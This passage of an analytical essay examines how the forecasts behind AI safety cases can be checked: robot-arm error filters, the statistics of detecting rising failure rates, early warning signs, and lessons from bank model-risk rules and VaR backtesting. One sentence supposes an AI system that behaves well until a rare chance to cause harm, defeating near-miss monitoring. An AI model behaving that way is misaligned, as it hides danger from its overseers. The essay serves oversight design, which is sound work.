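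In 480 runs on a real arm, the task was to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed, and counted how many failures each filter prevented:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | All the filters prevented many failures |
| Sudden forceful throw | The observed-error and ensemble filters prevented many, the others few |
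| Delayed camera images | The best of the other filters prevented 50% fewer than the observed-error filter |

Ensemble disagreement was therefore useful when a movement looked unfamiliar, as the forceful throw did, but much less useful when the inputs looked normal but the predictions were wrong.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter only reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It also takes roughly 40 milliseconds to compute each step, about twice as long as the others. Their coverage theorem assumes that new trips are exchangeable with the calibration trips, which may be false once the filter makes recovery movements that weren't in the calibration data. The comparison isn't entirely independent of the world model, since the program that interprets the camera image also receives the model's prediction.

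A developer who checks a forecast only against other forecasts can miss errors that they share. Suppose one AI model predicts what people will ask a chatbot next year, and four others review the prediction and agree. If all five learned from the same old conversations, they may all fail to foresee that a pharmacy chain will use the chatbot on its website. A few hundred real conversations from that website would be better evidence than another model's review.

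### How many conversations it takes to notice

Observations have a limit of their own, because rare failures take a long time to count. Suppose the failure rate rises from p₀ to p₁. A developer who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise needs about

n = (1.645·√p₀ + 0.84·√p₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)²

conversations. For a rise from 10 to 20 failures in 100,000, this is about 80,000. (The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation gives about 90,000.) The betting test would need about as many on average if it started when the rate changed.

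Detecting that a rare failure has doubled from a rate of p₀ takes about n = 8/p₀ conversations. For example, noticing a rise from one in ten million to two in ten million takes about 80 million conversations. These numbers assume that someone recognises every failure. If reviewers check only 1% of conversations, the chatbot has to handle 100 times as many.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected detection delay that is shorter for larger increases in risk. If the alarm is set to go off at the second failure, a tenfold rise from a failure rate of one in ten million would take about three million conversations to detect.

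A popular chatbot can reach 80 million conversations quickly, so this limit may be tolerable for mild harms. It is not tolerable for catastrophes, because about 16 failures will occur in those 80 million conversations at the new rate. Detecting a doubling takes about 16 failures, however rare the failure is. With more users, both the alarm and the 16 failures come sooner. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues limited the risk of an event with at least 1,000 deaths to one in ten million per year. Counting such events would take about 80 million years to reveal that the risk had doubled.

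### Earlier warning signs

A developer can instead count something that happens more often than the harm and comes before it, such as questions about combining medicines. The developer can then act before anyone has received dangerous advice. To notice a rise in the share of these questions from 1% to 10%, the developer needs only 29 randomly chosen conversations and can raise an alarm if two or more are about that topic. The chance of a false alarm is then about 3%, and the chance of noticing the rise is 80%.

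Other forecasts have similar warning signs. A driverless car can record how hard the cars ahead of it brake, which would show, before any collision, that an assumed limit of 8 m/s² is too low. A company with two safeguards can count the dangerous requests that get past the first and are stopped by the second. If the first safeguard misses 1% of dangerous requests, about 800 such requests are enough to notice a doubling of that rate. This count doesn't replace testing the two safeguards together.

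A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to respond. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examines alarms that monitor a language model's answer as the model writes each token (a word or part of a word). Requiring several suspicious tokens in a row, at the same overall rate of false alarms, marked more tokens before the failure but did not make the first alarm come earlier. The sepsis model shows another way to overestimate how early a warning comes. At Oregon Health & Science University, its correct warnings came a median of 10.3 hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but only 3.4 hours before the first sign that doctors had recognised the illness.

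The developer also has to show that the warning sign is connected to the harm, which is itself a forecast. Past data can support this forecast for frequent failures, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, the developer has to argue from how the harm would come about, for instance that an attacker would need many failed attempts before succeeding. That argument fails if attackers practise on another company's model first. An AI system that behaves well until it gets a rare opportunity to cause harm would also produce no near misses to count. A monitor can't replace limits on what the system is able to do as protection against such failures.

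## How banks check the models they rely on

Banks compare one kind of forecast with the outcome every trading day. Since the 1990s, international rules have specified in advance what happens to a bank whose forecasts fail too often. AI developers have no comparable record, so they can learn from how these checks performed in a financial crisis, a trading scandal and a pandemic.

### Model risk and the American guidance

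In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on those estimates. A statistical forecast of what people will ask a chatbot closely resembles such a model.

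Even a sound model can carry high model risk if someone misapplies it, so when a bank extends a model to a new use, the regulators recommend considering further analysis of that use and reviewing the existing controls. Ariane 5 had a similar problem, because it reused alignment software that was adequate for the earlier rocket it was written for.

The regulators divide validation into three parts, which the chatbot developer could apply to the forecast that 1% of questions will be about combining medicines:

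- Conceptual soundness concerns how someone built the model, including its assumptions, data and judgements. A validator might ask why last year's customers should resemble next year's.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened, for example by backtesting. Here it would compare the 1% with the actual share.
- Ongoing monitoring looks for changes in products, clients or markets that could make the model unreliable. The pharmacy chain's contract would be such a change, and a monitor who reads contracts could notice it before the first customer asks a question.

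The guiding principle of the 2011 guidance was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The idea remains in the 2026 text, under which the people doing the analysis should have expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed.

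A critic's influence over decisions is easy to neglect. The Boeing engineer who asked whether a mistaken activation of MCAS should be classified as catastrophic was right to ask, but the company kept the lower classification. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could publish their criticisms but could not delay a deployment.

Banks should also assess model risk in aggregate, because several models may rely on the same data, method or assumption. Suppose an AI company has eight safety cases that all assume capabilities double every seven months. If the true figure is 3.6 months, all eight expire early. Eight separate reviewers might each accept the assumption as a small risk without anyone seeing the combined risk.

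A bank can find such overlaps if it keeps an inventory of its models. The regulators suggest that it hold enough information to understand the models' risks individually and in aggregate. Even a model the bank considers immaterial belongs in the inventory, with a note of the conditions that would make it material, which RAND's planners would call signposts.

Many banks buy models from suppliers who won't reveal the code or the data. The regulators still expect banks to apply the principles to these models, and recommend that they study what they can of the supplier's design and development data, then monitor the results themselves. Companies that build products on another company's language model are in the same position.

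### What the 2026 text leaves out

The new guidance is not enforceable. The FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

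The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but covers other kinds of AI model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies will issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They appear not to have done so by early December 2026.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the 2011 guidance did not fit large language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. One reason is that agents work in networks, where one agent's output becomes another's input and errors can spread. The 2011 guidance gave each model a named owner and an independent validator, and it is unclear who would fill those roles for a network. Harker (2026) is less concerned, arguing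 in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools they can use.

The OCC has since filled part of the gap. On 4 November 2026, it announced a framework for its own examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework covers generative and agentic systems. In it, the OCC suggests that banks scale their controls to the consequences of a failure rather than to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

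*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the framework sets no enforceable standards either. The framework suggests that a bank write down what an agent is and is not designed to do, who may call on it, which systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. These details define the scope much better than "internal deployment" does. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

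Supervisors don't need a rule to question banks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators have been questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

### Value-at-risk and the traffic light

The forecast that banks check daily is called value-at-risk (VaR). A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. A common way to calculate it is historical simulation:

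1. Record how prices, interest rates and exchange rates moved on each of the last 500 trading days.
2. Calculate what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of those days.
3. Sort the results and take the fifth-largest loss.

The forecast premise is that tomorrow will resemble those 500 days, so after two calm years the VaR will be low, even the day before a crash.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, published *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*, which set out how supervisors should test these forecasts when a bank uses its own model to calculate the capital it must hold against trading losses. National authorities have copied the test into their rulebooks. In Bahrain's version, *Backtesting*, the bank counts the days among the last 250 on which its trading loss exceeded the VaR. An accurate model should produce an average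 of 2.5 such days, called exceptions.

The number of exceptions puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone. According to *Backtesting exception KPI*, yellow begins at the smallest number of exceptions for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer, and red begins where that chance reaches 99.99%. Over 250 days, yellow begins at five exceptions and red at ten.

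If each day has the same probability p of an exception, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding these up gives the chance of landing in each zone:

| Zone | Exceptions | Accurate model (1% of days) | Twice the promised rate (2%) | Four times (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
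| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 2.7% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 42.8% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.02% | 3.0% | 54.5% |

So the test flags about one accurate model in nine each year, and it misses a model with twice as many exceptions as promised almost half the time. Supervisors therefore treat a yellow result as inconclusive. *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from the Saudi central bank (SAMA), says a yellow result could come from an accurate or an inaccurate model, and encourages the bank to present more information before the supervisor acts. A red result almost never comes from an accurate model.

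Under the 1996 rules, a bank's capital for market risk was normally its average ten-day VaR multiplied by 3. The multiplier rose to between 3.4 and 3.85 in the yellow zone and to 4 in the red zone. Banks usually calculate ten-day VaR by multiplying one-day VaR by the square root of ten, so a bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million has a ten-day VaR of about $32 million. It would hold about $95 million in capital in the green zone and $126 million in the red zone.

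That penalty alone is too small to deter a bank from understating its risk. If a bank's model reports half the true VaR and daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed the reported figure about 31 times a year, which is well into the red zone. The bank must then hold four times its reported VaR, which is only twice the true VaR. An honest bank in the green zone holds three times the true VaR, so the dishonest bank still holds a third less capital. The supervisor therefore also needs the power to make the bank fix the model or stop using it.

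The test also doesn't account for the size of each exception. A bank with four losses of $1 billion against a VaR of $10 million would still be in the green zone. Partly for this reason, the Basel Committee's current standard bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, although it still uses VaR for backtesting.

### 2007 and 2008

The Swiss bank UBS reported 29 exceptions for 2007 and 50 for 2008. In 2008, losses therefore exceeded the 99% limit on about one trading day in five, which would essentially never happen if the model were accurate.

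UBS was an extreme case, but other banks had the same problem. O'Brien and Szerszeń, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied several large banks in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis* (2014). Before the crisis, the banks' VaR figures were highly conservative, so exceptions were rarer than the models predicted. During the crisis, exceptions were far too frequent and came in clusters.

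A supervisor who looked only at the traffic light before the crisis would therefore have seen years of green results, which were correct but were little help in predicting what would happen after the market changed. The clusters also matter for the table above, because its calculation assumes that exceptions are independent. A model can have the right number of exceptions over ten years and still have most of them in the same few months, when the bank is least able to absorb the losses.

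The Basel Committee responded in 2009 by adding a second figure, stressed VaR, which applies market movements from a year of severe financial stress to the bank's current portfolio. The bank no longer has to predict when the next crisis will come, but it still has to assume that the crisis will be roughly as bad as the worst one in its data and will hit the same kinds of asset.

### JPMorgan's new model

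In January 2012, an investment unit of JPMorgan Chase exceeded its VaR limit because of very large positions in credit derivatives, which pay out depending on whether companies default. At the end of that month, the bank switched the unit to a new VaR model. Its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, back under the limit, although the positions had not shrunk. The unit lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to a US Senate subcommittee's investigation.

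The new model had passed an internal review, but JPMorgan's inquiry later found that it ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This understated volatility by about half and lowered the VaR. The bank went back to the old model in May and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

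SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when this happened. The people who wanted the model also wanted to end the limit breach. The bank's review group was competent to criticise the model and had found problems with it, but the group had too little influence and did not insist that the bank fix the problems before using the model.

Pressure affected the recorded outcomes as well as the forecast. The Senate investigators found that traders had hidden losses by valuing their positions too favourably, and JPMorgan had to reduce its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. Backtesting the model against the traders' valuations would have made it look better than it was. An AI developer whose automatic grader misses misbehaviour has a similar problem, though the grader's error may be accidental.

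The investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's other limits in the first four months of 2012. The unit's managers ignored the warnings or raised the limits.

### March 2020

When the pandemic reached financial markets, many large banks recorded more exceptions in a few weeks than an accurate model should produce in a year. The S&P 500, an index of American shares, fell by 12% on 16 March. Under the rules, the banks' capital multipliers should have risen.

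Supervisors reduced the consequences instead. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority allowed banks to offset the extra capital by reducing another requirement. In June the European Union changed its law to let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in a bank's model.

There was a good argument for this, because if every bank has to raise capital in the same week, many will sell assets to reduce their requirements, and prices will fall further. This is another case where people's responses to a forecast change the outcome being forecast. A higher multiplier would also have been applied to a VaR that was already rising.

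But supervisors had set the penalty in advance to avoid arguing about it in an emergency, and they ended up arguing about it during the pandemic anyway. The distinction between a faulty model and an exceptional event is also doubtful. A VaR model is supposed to estimate how often large losses occur, so a model that treats a crash as nearly impossible is wrong even if nobody could have predicted the pandemic. A better rule would state in advance who can suspend the penalty, for how long and on what evidence.

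### When models disagree

Comparing a bank's model with other models would have given little warning of these failures. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016) compared common methods of forecasting market risk and found that their forecasts were similar in calm periods but differed significantly more during market distress.

One reason is that the methods weight past data differently. Suppose one model weights the last 500 days equally and another gives most weight to the last 30. After two calm years, both might give a VaR of $10 million. Two weeks into a crash, the second might give $40 million and the first only $15 million (these figures are invented). A validator could not have used the calm data to decide which model to prefer.

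SR 26-2 lists benchmarking against other models as a practical option when a model's theory is hard to evaluate. Benchmarking can catch a spreadsheet error in a quiet month, but agreement between models during that month is weak evidence that either will work in a crisis. If an AI developer has two forecasts of next year's use, disagreement between them after a new product launch would be more informative than agreement in a quiet month, because it would show how much the forecast depends on the choice of method.

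### Does validation create false confidence?

Some critics think formal checks can do harm. The American Banker piece lists Enron's risk committee, Arthur Andersen's quality controls and WorldCom's internal audit as arrangements that existed on paper but could not challenge anyone. It argues that many banks' AI policies are sometimes more dangerous than an acknowledged gap, because they make the bank appear to have dealt with a risk when it has not.

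JPMorgan's case supports this. Managers might have been cautious with an unreviewed spreadsheet, but the model's approval let them report that the unit was within its limit. Years of backtest results in the green zone before 2007 may have had a similar effect on a larger scale.

Regulators reply that validation was never supposed to be enough. The OCC (2011) wrote that model risk "can be diminished but not eliminated", so banks should also limit how they use models, monitor performance and supplement the results with other information. According to the 2026 text, material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

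This is a fair defence of the guidance, though it works less well for the practice. JPMorgan had other limits, and they did produce warnings. A developer who wants to avoid the same outcome should record what the validators failed to establish as prominently as what they confirmed, and should not let an approval raise any limit meant to guard against the model being wrong.

### What AI developers can copy

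Banks' practice of independent validation could be applied to deployment forecasts with little change. The validator wouldn't have to understand neural networks, and experience of the customers' business might be more useful. But the developer would have to give the validator the power to delay a release, and someone other than the product team would have to decide the validator's pay and promotion.

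An inventory of forecasts would take little work and would perhaps be more useful to an AI company than to a bank, because so many AI safety arguments rely on the same few forecasts. It could list the safety cases that use each forecast, the date of the forecast's last check and the person responsible. When METR changes its estimate of the doubling time, the company could find every affected case in an afternoon.

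Developers could also copy the banks' traffic-light system. Suppose a company tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour and each week publishes an upper limit for each one, set at a level it expects the actual rate to exceed 1% of the time. After thirteen weeks it would have compared 260 limits with actual rates, about as many comparisons as a bank collects in a year. If enough rates exceeded their limits to put the company in the yellow zone, it might have to double the failure rates in its safety case. In the red zone, it might have to withdraw the newest tools until it had explained the errors. The zones would need different boundaries from the banks', because one new business customer could push several rates over their limits at once.

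The experience of 2012 and 2020 suggests that the company should not be able to waive these consequences on its own. The consequences also have to outweigh what the company gains from an optimistic forecast, which the multiplier in the Basel rules does not do.

Buffers that don't depend on a model may be the most valuable banking practice to copy. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee introduced a leverage ratio, which requires core capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, however safe its models make that exposure look. A bank with $1 trillion of exposure needs at least $30 billion of core capital, and a spreadsheet error in its VaR model can't lower that. The $100 cap on an AI agent's refunds works the same way. Both rules have the disadvantage of treating different cases alike. A leverage ratio treats a government bond like a risky loan, which can encourage banks to hold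 more risky loans, and a refund cap also blocks large refunds that customers deserve.

### Where the comparison fails

A bank learns the outcome of its VaR forecast every day, and at the 99% level even an accurate model produces exceptions in an ordinary year. At 99.99%, an accurate model would produce one exception in 40 years of trading on average, so the backtest would be almost useless. Safety cases for catastrophic harm have to support far stricter claims, which would take too long to test by counting failures.

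Banks also have this difficulty outside trading. The Basel rules for loans set capital to cover losses in all but one year in 1,000, and no bank has a thousand years of data. Supervisors must rely on reviews of a model's conceptual soundness, simple minimum requirements and stress tests, in which a bank calculates its losses in a specified crisis. Those methods are a closer guide for AI developers than the VaR backtest, though their record is harder to judge.

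The other difference is that banks can cover their losses with capital. If a bank with enough capital underestimates its trading risk, the loss falls on its shareholders rather than its depositors. An AI company could similarly set money aside to compensate customers for mistakes that money can repair. Insurance may be less help than it was. American Banker reports that since January 2026, standard policy endorsements have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

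A financial reserve cannot undo an attack that kills 1,000 people, so a developer still has to limit what the system can do to prevent harm of that kind.
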